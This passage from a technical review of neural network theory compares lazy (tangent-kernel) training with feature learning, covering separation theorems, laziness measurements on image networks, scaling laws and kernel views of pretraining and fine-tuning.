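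Tong and Pehlevan prove that the hidden vectors with the largest average margin have this form if the activation is quadratic, the output weights are frozen at +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and L tends to infinity. They also derive an approximate formula for the test accuracy of a ReLU network in the rich regime with finite L. The formula gives 91% for three symbols and 97% for five, regardless of d, and their simulations match it.

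For a lazy network, the test error is at most a constant times e^(−L/d²), so on the order of d² symbols are enough. This upper bound does not prove that a lazy network needs that many. The evidence that it does comes from simulations, in which the number of symbols needed for high accuracy grew in a way consistent with d². The gap is therefore less firmly established than those for polynomials and staircases.

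More feature learning does not always help on this kind of task. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns on two artificial image tasks, but the richest network did worst at judging whether two photographs belonged to the same class, possibly because it overfitted.

### Kinks that never reach the data

Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, describe a failure with a different cause. Here the network starts with too few distinct features, and training does not supply the missing ones. The input is a single number, and the network is

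f(x) = c + Σ_r a_r σ(w_r x + b_r).

Training updates both layers and the biases b_r, but every bias starts at zero, the default in some common software. The response of neuron r has a kink at x = −b_r/w_r, so all the kinks start at x = 0.

The initial tangent kernel can therefore represent only functions that are straight lines on either side of zero. Four numbers determine such a function, so with more than four training inputs the Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. Du and colleagues avoid this in their convergence proof by assuming that no two inputs are parallel, but any two non-zero scalar inputs are parallel. Adding biases that start at zero does not remove the zero eigenvalue.

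To fit a curved target, some of the network's kinks must move in among the data. Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that, for a large class of data distributions, the probability that none do tends to one as the numbers of neurons and examples grow together at suitable rates. Gradient descent then settles in a poor local minimum, where the network fits one straight line to the negative inputs and another to the positive ones. In their illustration, all 300 data points lie at least 0.5 from zero, and none of the 16 kinks moves further than 0.2.

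The training method is therefore not universally consistent, so its error need not approach the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows. Support vector machines and other standard kernel methods can be universally consistent, so fixed features do better in this comparison. The result extends to multi-dimensional inputs that lie on a line through the origin. For some datasets, even a network with more neurons than examples gets stuck. An earlier proposal by Steinwart avoids the problem by scattering the initial kinks among the data.

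### Targets with more structure

Other separations use targets with richer structure than a function of a few directions. In *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), the target is a polynomial of degree 2^(L−1) that an L-layer network builds by repeated composition. A kernel method needs more than C(d, 2^(L−1))/1000 examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k coordinates out of d. If L grows slowly with d, this lower bound exceeds every fixed power of d. A deep network with all its layers trained needs only polynomially many examples, if the contributions of successive layers differ enough in strength.

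Some kernel methods adapt to the data. Recursive Feature Machines alternate between fitting a kernel and reweighting the input directions according to how strongly the fitted function depends on them. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) constructs a task on which this approach fails. The inputs form K clusters, and the label depends on a different direction in each cluster. Each of the K directions matters in some cluster, so a single reweighting for the whole input space cannot discard any of them. A two-layer network can assign different neurons to different clusters, and its error tends to zero with a number of examples polynomial in K. The adaptive kernel fails when the number of examples is any fixed power of K. The theorem concerns the network that best fits the data under a limit on its weights, not one found by gradient descent.

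Ganguli and Constantinescu obtain a gap even with low-dimensional inputs, which lie on a circle. The target is a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks, which a network with L layers of two neurons each can represent exactly. They conclude that the tangent kernel needs at least order 4^L examples because it favours smooth functions, whereas the best possible method needs a number polynomial in L. The exponent probably depends on the label noise and the regression penalty. Without either, slightly more than 2^L examples should be enough to fit every tooth, but that is still exponential in L.

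This gap concerns the information in the data, not what training achieves. Ganguli and Constantinescu note that gradient descent fails to fit the sawtooth even at moderate depth. They also found that the tangent kernel did at least as well as a trained network on smooth targets.

### Arbitrary inputs and sharp thresholds

The separations for polynomials and staircases assume a particular distribution of inputs, such as Gaussian vectors or random bits. Barzilai removed this restriction in October 2026, answering an open question from the same year. The input consists of k blocks of k² bits. Each block has a rule that requires certain of its bits to have certain values, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. Any fixed feature map that represents all such targets needs a dimension of at least 2^(ck), for some constant c. A two-layer ReLU network learns each target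 under every input distribution, in a time of at most

exp(C k^(2/3) log²(k/ε)),

where ε is the permitted error and C is a constant.

Training adds random noise to the hidden biases, takes one step on the hidden layer using only the signs of the gradients, and then trains the output layer. After the hidden step, some neurons compute the number of bits in a particular set that have the wrong value, and the output layer combines these counts to approximate the rules. Connecting each neuron to a single block makes the task easier, because the grouping of the bits does not have to be learned. The advantage over fixed features is also asymptotic. With the unknown constants set to one, the bound on the network's time falls below the bound on the fixed-feature dimension only when k exceeds 200 million.

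Other recent work asks how many examples any method needs before it can detect a feature at all. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, study a teacher network whose width is proportional to d and whose neurons have output weights v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ … of decreasing size. They find that the best possible learner can recover neuron i only if

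(n/d) v_i² / (noise variance + current error)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. As n grows, the neurons become learnable one after another, each in a sudden jump. If v_i falls in proportion to 1/i, quadrupling the data roughly doubles the number of learnable neurons until none are left.

The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics and covers activations without a quadratic component, such as odd functions. Simulations agree with it. Students trained with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, came close to the optimal rates when their width was near the number of learnable neurons. Wider students did worse because they fitted noise in directions they did not yet have enough data to learn.

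## Measurements on practical networks

Theorists designed the targets in the previous section to separate fixed features from learned ones. Results on those targets don't show whether an ordinary network trained on photographs or text is lazy, or how much accuracy it would lose if it were. Answering these questions first requires measuring laziness in a trained network, and each of the usual measures can miss something.

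### Measures of laziness

For ReLU networks, the simplest measure is the share of activations that training leaves unchanged. Chizat and colleagues check whether each neuron is on or off for each test image before and after training, then average the share of unchanged states over the layers. A neuron that is on for half of the images would score about 50% by chance, so the useful range is roughly 50% to 100%. In a two-layer network with a frozen output layer, a score of 100% means that the network equals its linearised model on those images. This does not hold for deeper networks, because the weights in several layers can grow together and multiply one another's effect without switching any neuron on or off.

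A second measure compares the tangent kernel K_T at the end of training with the initial kernel K_0:

‖K_T − K_0‖ / ‖K_0‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries over pairs of test inputs. Geiger and colleagues used this ratio to locate the boundary between the regimes. It can overstate feature learning. If training merely doubles every entry of the kernel, the ratio is 1, although kernel regression with the doubled kernel makes the same predictions.

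Kernel–label alignment is unaffected by such rescaling. For n labels of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and a kernel matrix K whose rows and columns have had their means subtracted, it is

yᵀK y / (n ‖K‖).

The alignment is 1 if K is proportional to yyᵀ, meaning that the kernel treats all inputs of one class as identical. If the kernel gives different inputs zero similarity, the alignment is about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. One can compute the alignment from the hidden responses instead of the tangent kernel. Either version can miss useful features that vary within a class.

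Small changes in a few directions are another difficulty. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2023), Wang, Engel and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the weight and kernel matrices instead of their overall change. They trained one two-layer network with 1,500 neurons on 2,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. The target was a single-index function plus a small multiple of ‖x‖².

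| Training method | Learning rate | Eigenvalues after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | Unchanged overall | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | Unchanged overall | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | One outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Many large values (a heavy tail) | 0.211 |
| Linearised model | – | – | 0.319 |

The outlier's eigenvector was aligned with the target's direction, so the network had learned the relevant feature while most of its spectrum kept its initial shape. A measure of total change could easily miss such an outlier. A random 1,500 by 1,000 Gaussian matrix has a norm of about 1,225, and its largest singular value is about 70. Adding one direction with a singular value of 100 would create a clear outlier but change the matrix by only 8% of its norm. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a frozen output layer and small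 enough steps, a sufficiently wide network keeps its overall distribution of eigenvalues throughout training, but their theorem does not exclude outliers.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, measure the geometry of the hidden responses. For each class, they take the region that the last layer's responses to its images fill. They then split the classes into two random groups, project the responses onto randomly chosen directions, and check whether a flat boundary separates the groups. The manifold capacity is the number of classes divided by the number of directions that separation requires. If ten classes need 20 directions the capacity is 0.5, and if they need only eight it is 1.25. Approximately,

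capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R is the radius of a class region relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is the effective number of directions in which it varies.

Capacity also describes the features a network has before training, while measures of change do not. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their hidden responses back into themselves, on simulated decision tasks. Networks with initial weight matrices of different rank finished with about the same capacity, but the low-rank ones changed more because they started lower. In another test, on artificial clusters of points, capacity correctly ranked the quality of the initial features, while the alignment between hidden responses and labels ranked it in the wrong order.

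For a two-layer network with frozen random output weights, Chou and colleagues extend the one-step analysis of Ba and colleagues to classification. They prove that capacity after the step increases with the step size and that accuracy increases with capacity. Their experiments also show that richer training is not always better. They trained VGG-11, a standard image network, on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, then fitted a new output layer on top of its frozen hidden layers to recognise the 100 classes of a related dataset. As the original training became richer, accuracy on the new classes rose and then fell sharply, while accuracy on the original classes did not fall.

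### Making VGG-11 lazy

Chizat and colleagues ran the best-known test of lazy training on real images, using the network VGG-11 and the dataset CIFAR-10. VGG-11 is convolutional, so most of its layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels.

The experiments multiplied the network's output by a factor α, which ranged from 1 (the standard setting) to 10⁷ in factors of ten. They also subtracted the initial output, as in the theory, and divided the square loss by α². Each run lasted 70 epochs (passes through the training set) and used ordinary data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. An initial learning rate of 1 gave the best test accuracy at every α.

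Test accuracy dropped considerably as α increased and then levelled off, as expected once the network follows its linearised model. Surprisingly, the lazy networks underfitted the training set rather than overfitting it, and their training loss stayed far from zero for every α of 10 or more.

A wider network might suit the linearised model better, so Chizat and colleagues repeated the test with wider versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, another standard design. VGG-11 had eight times as many channels (each the set of responses from one filter) per layer, and ResNet-18 had seven times as many. For the lazy versions, they set α to 10⁷, switched to the cross-entropy loss and trained until test accuracy stopped improving. On average, 100% of the activations kept their initial state.

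| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Fixed wavelet filters | – | 82.3% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The results in the two middle rows come from earlier publications and use no data augmentation. The methods behind them do not learn features either, yet they beat the linearised networks by more than 20 points. So the lack of feature learning cannot fully explain the linearised networks' poor results.

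### Ill-conditioning and the exact kernel

Linearised VGG-11 was no more accurate on its training images than on new ones, so it was also failing to fit the data, not failing to generalise. Chizat and colleagues traced this to the eigenvalues of the initial tangent kernel. With 500 images and ten outputs, the kernel has 5,000 eigenvalues. The largest ten were about ten times larger than the next, and the rest fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. If that pattern holds throughout, the smallest eigenvalue is more than 4,000 times smaller than the largest.

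The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, so the directions with the smallest eigenvalues need thousands of times as many steps as the direction with the largest. A kernel matrix with such a wide range of eigenvalues is called ill-conditioned. Images of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, which suggests that the wide range comes from the architecture rather than the photographs.

Solving the kernel regression equations directly avoids slow training. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) did this for infinitely wide convolutional networks in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. In a fully connected network, where every neuron receives all the responses of the layer below, the tangent kernel is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the similarity of the two inputs as they enter that layer, multiplied by the similarity of the activation derivatives at every hidden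 layer from there to the output. With one hidden layer, the two terms are K_hidden and K_output.

The kernel is harder to calculate for a convolutional network because the calculation uses the similarity between every position in one image and every position in the other. With 1,024 positions per image, each pair of images involves about a million pairs of positions. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute these similarities layer by layer. Their best kernel, for an 11-layer network, reached 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

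This was 10 points higher than any earlier result for a fixed kernel derived from a random network. Arora and colleagues also trained finite-width networks of the same architecture without data augmentation or batch normalisation (a rescaling of the hidden responses during training), and these did five or six points better than the kernel. That gap is much smaller than the 28 points between standard and linearised VGG-11, although the two are not directly comparable because the architectures and training differ. The exact kernel's result still shows that a fixed tangent kernel can classify these photographs far better than the linearised networks did.

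A finite linearised network also gives only a noisy approximation to the infinite-width kernel. Arora and colleagues found that using this approximation could lower accuracy by five percentage points, even on the easier task of telling aeroplanes from cars.

### Finite networks against their own kernels

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues made the comparison more systematically. They compared three kinds of finite network with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10: fully connected networks, convolutional networks that flatten the final responses into one list, and convolutional networks that average them over all positions (global average pooling). They first trained the finite networks with a small constant learning rate and no regularisation, to stay as close to the theory as possible.

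Under these conditions the kernels performed better than the first two kinds of network and worse than the third. Noise from random initial weights did not fully explain this ranking. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks brought fully connected networks level with their kernels, but put pooled convolutional networks well ahead of the best kernel.

Lee and colleagues also linearised the finite pooled network and, like Chizat and colleagues, had trouble training the linearised model. After more than 10 million steps, its training accuracy was below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%, worse than both the original network and the infinite-width kernel. Pooling worsens the kernel's conditioning by a factor equal to the number of positions, here 1,024. Solving for the kernel's predictions directly is also limited, because at around 10,000 examples single-precision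 rounding errors swamp the pooled kernel's smallest eigenvalues.

They then restored some standard training practices. A larger learning rate improved most networks by one or two points, and one type of flattened network by five. Weight decay added another one or two points. It moves a network away from its kernel because it pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty in kernel regression in effect pulls them towards their initial values. Weight decay and early stopping together raised the flattened networks by 10 to 15 points and put them ahead of their kernels. Comparisons that omit these methods therefore understate the performance of finite networks.

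Two results favour fixed features, however. Rescaling the images beforehand to make their main patterns of variation more equal in strength brought the pooled kernel to within one or two points of its network. And when Lee and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each kernel, the one corresponding to training only the output layer usually did better than the full tangent kernel. Training the hidden layers lazily thus usually gave no advantage over leaving them random. On such tasks, training hidden layers is probably worthwhile only if their features change.

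### Where lazy training predicts better

Geiger and colleagues varied α within a single architecture, so their networks differed only in how much they learned features. For each task, they used 10,000 training images and randomly divided the original classes into two groups.

| Network | Images | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Handwritten letters | Lazy |
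| Fully connected | Clothing | Lazy |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Digits reduced to 10 numbers each | Feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional | Clothing | Unclear, best at intermediate α |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |

The advantage of lazy training in fully connected networks remained on the clothing images after Geiger and colleagues averaged the predictions of 20 networks. Averaging removes most of the variation due to initial weights, so steadier predictions do not explain the advantage. The pattern also held with nine hidden layers instead of three, and with training on CIFAR-10 using Adam instead of gradient flow.

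These results contradict any general rule that learned features predict better, but they come from small training sets and artificial groupings. A random grouping puts unrelated objects under one label, which may reduce the benefit of learning what the members of a class have in common. Geiger and colleagues suggest repeating the test with meaningful groups, and they note that theory offers little quantitative guidance on which regime should perform better.

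On the clothing task, kernel regression with the tangent kernel taken from the end of training had essentially the same test error as the trained network. A kernel method therefore describes the final network well, but its kernel depends on the labels.

### The beginning of training

The initial kernel describes the start of training well even for networks that later leave the lazy regime. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) explains why with a theorem for a two-layer network in which only the hidden layer is trained. With slight changes, the theorem also covers training both layers together.

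For inputs of length one in d dimensions, the cosine c between two random inputs is typically about 1/√d. For such a small c, the kernel of the frozen-output ReLU network is approximately

K_hidden(x, x′) ≈ c/4 + c²/(2π).

The first term is the kernel of a linear model. The second averages 1/(2πd), which is the kernel of a constant added to the output. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, the error in the linear part of the target decays at a rate of about n/(4d) = 25 and the error in the constant part at about n/(2πd) = 16. All other patterns have rates of order one or smaller. The network therefore learns the best linear function before it learns much else.

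Hu and colleagues prove that the network and this linear model make nearly the same predictions for about (d log d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate in their scaling. If the inputs vary by comparable amounts in every direction, the linear model comes close to its optimum in that time. The width only has to exceed d by a factor of a small power of d, so the network can have far fewer neurons than examples. Agreement with the initial kernel early in training is therefore weak evidence that a network will remain lazy.

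Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the tangent kernel of several image networks through training. The kernel changed fastest at the start, and within three or four epochs it predicted much better than the initial kernel. After 15% to 45% of the training time, kernel regression with the kernel at that point matched the fully trained network. This agrees with the result of Geiger and colleagues for the end of training and suggests that much of the useful change in the kernel happens early.

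### How error falls with more data

Measuring accuracy at only one dataset size can miss a difference that grows with the amount of data. In many experiments the test error falls approximately as n^(−β), where n is the number of examples, so the exponent β measures how quickly the error falls as n grows.

A rough argument shows how a fixed kernel produces such a law. It assumes that n examples are enough to learn the target along about the first n eigenvectors of the kernel, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If the target's squared size along the kth eigenvector falls as k^(−(1+β)), the unlearned part is the sum of these terms beyond k = n, which is proportional to n^(−β). The kernel and the target therefore fix the exponent before training starts. A network that learns features can change the eigenvectors so that more of the target lies along the first few, and the argument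 then no longer determines its exponent.

In a related study reported by Geiger and colleagues, the error of a convolutional network on handwritten digits fell with dataset size n as n^(−1/3) under lazy training and as n^(−1/2) under feature learning. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data under lazy training and four times as much under feature learning. Feature learning had the lower error at every dataset size they tried.

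*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas et al., 2022) compared networks with their infinite-width kernels and with kernels taken from finite networks at initialisation and after various amounts of training. The networks' error fell faster with more data than the kernels' error did, even when the kernels came from partly trained networks. This suggests that a network keeps using additional data to improve its features after a partly trained kernel has stopped changing, which is consistent with the finding that a kernel from late in training can match its network.

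### Scaling laws from fixed-feature models

Developers of large language models use similar power laws, in model size as well as data, to decide how to allocate compute. Much of the theory behind these laws uses random features or fixed kernels because these models are solvable. Simon and colleagues say that linearised models yield accurate predictions of their own test error and reproduce scaling laws, but often overestimate how much data a real network needs. They wrote in 2026 that no theory yet reliably predicts the exponents of realistic networks from the data and the architecture, although some recent work has made progress.

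In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) give a recent example of how a fixed-feature model can be informative but may also mislead. They trained the output weights of random-feature models with 25 to 5,000 neurons and measured how the error fell with the width m. The variance of the inputs along the ith direction fell as i^(−(1+s)), where s is typically about 1 for natural language.

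| Spectral exponent s | Gradient descent | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The entries are exponents of m, so larger values mean that adding neurons reduces the error more. The natural gradient rescales each step so that the error decays equally fast in every direction. At s = 1, halving the error takes about nine times as many neurons with the natural gradient and roughly 350 times as many with gradient descent. The gradient descent figure is very uncertain because the fitted exponent is 0.12 ± 0.07.

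Ramani and Jain conclude that the optimiser changes the exponent and not just the speed of training, but their setup supports a weaker conclusion. The problem is convex, gradient descent stops after 2,000 steps, and the natural-gradient version solves the equations directly. Much of the difference in exponent may therefore come from directions that gradient descent has not had time to learn, because of the same ill-conditioning that held back linearised VGG-11. Limiting the number of steps is realistic, but it makes the measured exponent depend on the limit.

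Ramani and Jain are cautious about applying the result to language models, because the random-feature model is lazy and leaves out both depth and attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. Published tests on transformers disagree. In one, optimisers that rescale the gradient in a similar way kept an advantage of about 1.4 times in computation for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In another, the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A constant advantage would mean the exponent had not changed, while a shrinking one would contradict the random-feature model, which predicts that the advantage grows. Ramani and Jain propose measuring the exponents directly by training transformers the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but this was beyond their budget.

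### Missing measurements on large transformers

Direct measurements of laziness come mainly from image classifiers that are very small by current standards. Chou and colleagues studied VGG-11 and ResNet-18 in 2025 and left transformers to future work. None of the kernel studies described here follows a large language model through pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

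The amount of computation is one obstacle to measuring language models this way. Computing the kernel spectrum of VGG-11 required the gradients of 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 images. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has 25 million outputs on 500 passages, even counting only the next fragment after each passage. If the model has a billion weights, each gradient is a list of a billion numbers. Researchers could sample a small share of the outputs, or count unchanged activations instead, but a sample may miss rare outliers like those Wang and colleagues found.

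The available evidence on transformers is indirect. The CompleteP experiments favoured a scaling that keeps each block out of the lazy regime, but they did not measure how far any kernel moved. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear, but fine-tuning starts from features the model has already learned in pre-training. Measuring laziness during pre-training would require weights saved from the first steps, because the kernels of image networks changed most at the start of training.

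## Pretraining, fine-tuning and current uses of the approximation

Developers usually train practical networks in two stages. They pretrain on a large, general dataset, then fine-tune the resulting weights on a smaller dataset for a more specific task. Fine-tuning needs few examples because pretraining has already produced useful features. A network that stayed lazy throughout pretraining would lack these features. But even when a network learns features during pretraining, its fine-tuning may be close to linear.

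### Why lazy pretraining does not transfer

The simplest way to reuse a pretrained network is to discard its output layer, keep the hidden weights fixed and train a new output layer on the new task. In a two-layer network, what the new layer learns depends on the hidden responses h_r(x) = σ(w_r · x) only through the kernel K_output. If pretraining shifts each response by Δ_r(x), Yang and Hu expand the change in this kernel as

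(1/m) Σ_r [Δ_r(x) h_r(x′) + h_r(x) Δ_r(x′) + Δ_r(x) Δ_r(x′)].

With the factor 1/√m in front of the network, each shift is about 1/√m, so the whole expression is at most of that order. For 10,000 neurons, a kernel with diagonal entries of 0.5 changes by roughly 0.01 or less. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel does not change, and the new output layer learns exactly what it would have learned on random weights. Under mean-field or maximal-update scaling, the shifts are of order one and the kernel changes.

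Fine-tuning the hidden layers as well does not help. With a new random output layer, the tangent kernel depends on the hidden responses and the activation pattern, and pretraining barely changes either. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining in the kernel limit is no better than random initialisation, even if fine-tuning updates the whole network or a new deep network replaces the output layer.

A network can also keep its old output layer, as one with a fixed output layer would. It then starts the new task from the pretrained function f_pre, and lazy fine-tuning gives

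f(x) = f_pre(x) + k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ (y − u_pre),

where u_pre lists the pretrained predictions on the new training inputs. Suppose that f_pre equals 0.8 at a test input perpendicular to all of the new training inputs. K_hidden is zero there, so fine-tuning leaves the prediction at 0.8. If the correct label is 1, pretraining has reduced the error from 1 to 0.2. If the new task reverses every label, pretraining has raised the error from 1 to 1.8, even though both tasks depend on the same features.

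### Word embeddings and few-shot learning

Yang and Hu tested the difference on Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. Their network had one hidden layer and no non-linearity, so they could compute its infinite-width limits on real text. They used the hidden vectors to answer analogy questions. To find the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman", one takes the vector for "man", subtracts "woman", adds "queen" and looks for the word whose vector has the largest inner product with the result.

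| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, feature learning | Infinite width, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 (71,291 words) | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 (142,276 words) | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

The finite networks used the maximal-update scaling, and their accuracy rose towards that of the feature-learning limit as they grew wider. In the kernel limit the word vectors stay random, so the network's answer is a uniform random choice from the vocabulary and is right about once in 71,000 questions on text8. The kernel limit's accuracy of zero therefore follows from the theory, while the experiment shows that the feature-learning limit matches finite networks on a realistic task.

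The second test was less one-sided, because the network kept its output layer between tasks. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network received one example of each of five characters and had to classify new drawings of them, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Pretraining used a method called MAML to search for starting weights from which a few gradient steps would learn such a task. The kernel limit of a linear network reached 41.68% accuracy, and one finite-width version that could learn features reached 64.54%. The feature-learning limit of the linear network also beat the kernel limit of a ReLU network, so on this task learning features mattered more than having a non-linear activation.

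### Can a feature be a combination of neurons?

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presented Yang and Hu's argument to AI safety researchers. GP stands for Gaussian process, which here describes an infinitely wide network with only its output layer trained. The post argued that in these models any meaningful detector, such as a neuron that responds to cars, would have to exist at initialisation, which is extremely unlikely.

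The commenter johnswentworth first objected that the argument covered only one step of gradient descent, whereas fitting the data takes many. The author replied that the original tangent-kernel paper proves the result for any number of steps, and johnswentworth accepted this. The more lasting objection was that a feature need not be a single neuron. Interpretability researchers often study combinations of many neurons, and small coordinated shifts in those neurons could add up to a large change in the combination. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the responses vary most, might reveal features that no single neuron shows.

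The author conceded that some combinations change by order one, but maintained that almost all do not. A two-layer network with output weights a_r = ±1 shows why both points hold. Its output is a combination of the m hidden responses, with coefficients a_r/√m, and training changes this output. But with 10,000 neurons and inputs of length one in 100 dimensions, the random initial weights already give the responses a variance of about 25 along each of 100 directions. The variance along the direction of the output is only about 1 when the labels are ±1, so principal component analysis would rank the learned direction below the random ones.

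The author also withdrew the claim that tangent-kernel models cannot transfer at all. These models do "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible", because pretraining changes only the starting function, which helps only if the old and new outputs are correlated. A study moved johnswentworth moderately towards the author's view. In it, the kernel's accuracy gap grew with task difficulty, from 0.5% on handwritten digits to 18% on part of ImageNet.

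In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) extend the idea of collective change with experiments on very wide ReLU networks. They find that the shift in each hidden response shrinks with width, but the length of the vector of all the shifts does not. They support this with a proof that the last hidden layer's responses do not stay constant, and conclude that a strict division between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple.

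The measurement is consistent with Yang and Hu's theorem. If 10,000 responses each shift by 0.01, the list of shifts has length 1, and that length stays the same at any width. The list of responses has length about 71, which grows with √m, so the relative change still vanishes as the width m increases. St-Arnaud and colleagues thus show that lazy training measurably changes the hidden layer, but they do not show that this change could help a new output layer learn a different task from fewer examples.

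### Linearising around pretrained weights

In the forum debate, johnswentworth pointed to a study that seemed to show successful transfer with a tangent kernel. The author read the study and found that the researchers had pretrained the network in the ordinary way before computing the kernel. This avoids Yang and Hu's objection, because the gradients at the pretrained weights already reflect learned features.

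The linearised model for fine-tuning is the same Taylor expansion as before, taken around the pretrained weights instead of random ones. Suppose the labels of both tasks depend on a single direction u, and pretraining has turned every hidden vector towards u or −u. K_output then depends on two inputs only through their components along u, so kernel regression with K_output only has to learn a function of one variable, however large d is.

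Real fine-tuning may stay close to this linearised model if the pretrained network already predicts the new labels fairly well, because its weights then need not move far. By the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, training is more likely to be lazy when the predictions start close to the labels.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to masked language models, an older type of model that learns by filling in missing words. In earlier work on images, kernel regression with the pretrained tangent kernel had come within six percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning on several recognition tasks. Malladi and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning on 14 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

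Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer for the task and trains all the weights. To classify a review as positive or negative, prompt-based fine-tuning adds a phrase such as "This is [MASK]" to the review and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" at the masked position. The output vectors for these words come from pretraining, so the new task is a special case of the pretraining task.

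The kernel performed well only with prompts, and only if the prompt was meaningful. When it did perform well, it often also described the path of fine-tuning. To explain this, Malladi and colleagues consider models of growing width and assume that an infinitely wide pretrained model solves the prompted task perfectly. The loss then has no slope at the start, and fine-tuning a very wide model requires only small changes. A randomly initialised output layer violates this assumption, because its first predictions are wrong however good the hidden features are. (In the experiments, they fitted the new output layer first and then trained all the weights, but the kernel still did poorly without a prompt.)

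The choice of optimiser changes the kernel. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount and uses little more than the sign of each gradient entry. The matching kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)).

If two inputs have gradients (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 3), training on one with gradient descent affects the other only 7% as much as it affects itself, whereas training with the sign rule affects both equally. The sign rule's kernel describes only the early stage of training, and Malladi and colleagues cite a proof that with large batches no kernel describes Adam's training in general.

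They also use the kernel to explain why methods such as LoRA, which restrict the weight changes to a small subspace, can match full fine-tuning. Lazy training depends on the gradients only through their inner products, and a random projection to far fewer dimensions roughly preserves those products.

### Reusing old features or learning new ones

If fine-tuning stays lazy, it can reuse pretrained features but not improve them. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out this trade-off in a solvable model, a version of the diagonal network of Woodworth and colleagues with separate hidden and output weights. It computes a linear function with coefficients

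β_i = a_i⁺ w_i⁺ − a_i⁻ w_i⁻.

After pretraining, the procedure keeps the size of the learned hidden weights, resets every output weight to a constant γ and arranges the signs so that the output starts at zero. Fine-tuning then fits the new data. Among all the coefficients that fit, gradient flow selects those with the smallest total cost Σ_i q(β_i), where

q(β_i) = (s_i/4) [1 − √(1 + z²) + z arcsinh z], with z = 2β_i/s_i,

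s_i = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_i/c)²)) + γ².

Here b_i is the coefficient learned in pretraining and c is the overall scale of the initial weights. The number λ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the hidden weights started larger than the output weights.

Pretraining affects the penalty on coefficient i only through s_i, and a larger b_i lowers that penalty. If s_i is large compared with β_i, the penalty is approximately β_i²/(2s_i), which is quadratic as in kernel regression. If s_i is small, the penalty is nearly proportional to |β_i|, which favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. The table evaluates the formula for γ = 0 and compares a direction with b_i = 1 to one that pretraining did not use, and only comparisons within a row matter.

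| Start of pretraining | Cost of β = 1, used direction | Cost of β = 1, new direction | Doubling β in a used direction multiplies its cost by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, larger hidden weights (c = 0.001, λ = 1) | 0.12 | 2.61 | 3.8 |
| Small, equal layers (c = 0.001, λ = 0) | 0.23 | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| Small, larger output weights (c = 0.001, λ = −0.99) | 2.15 | 5.26 | 2.3 |
| Large (c = 100, λ = 0) | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 4.0 |

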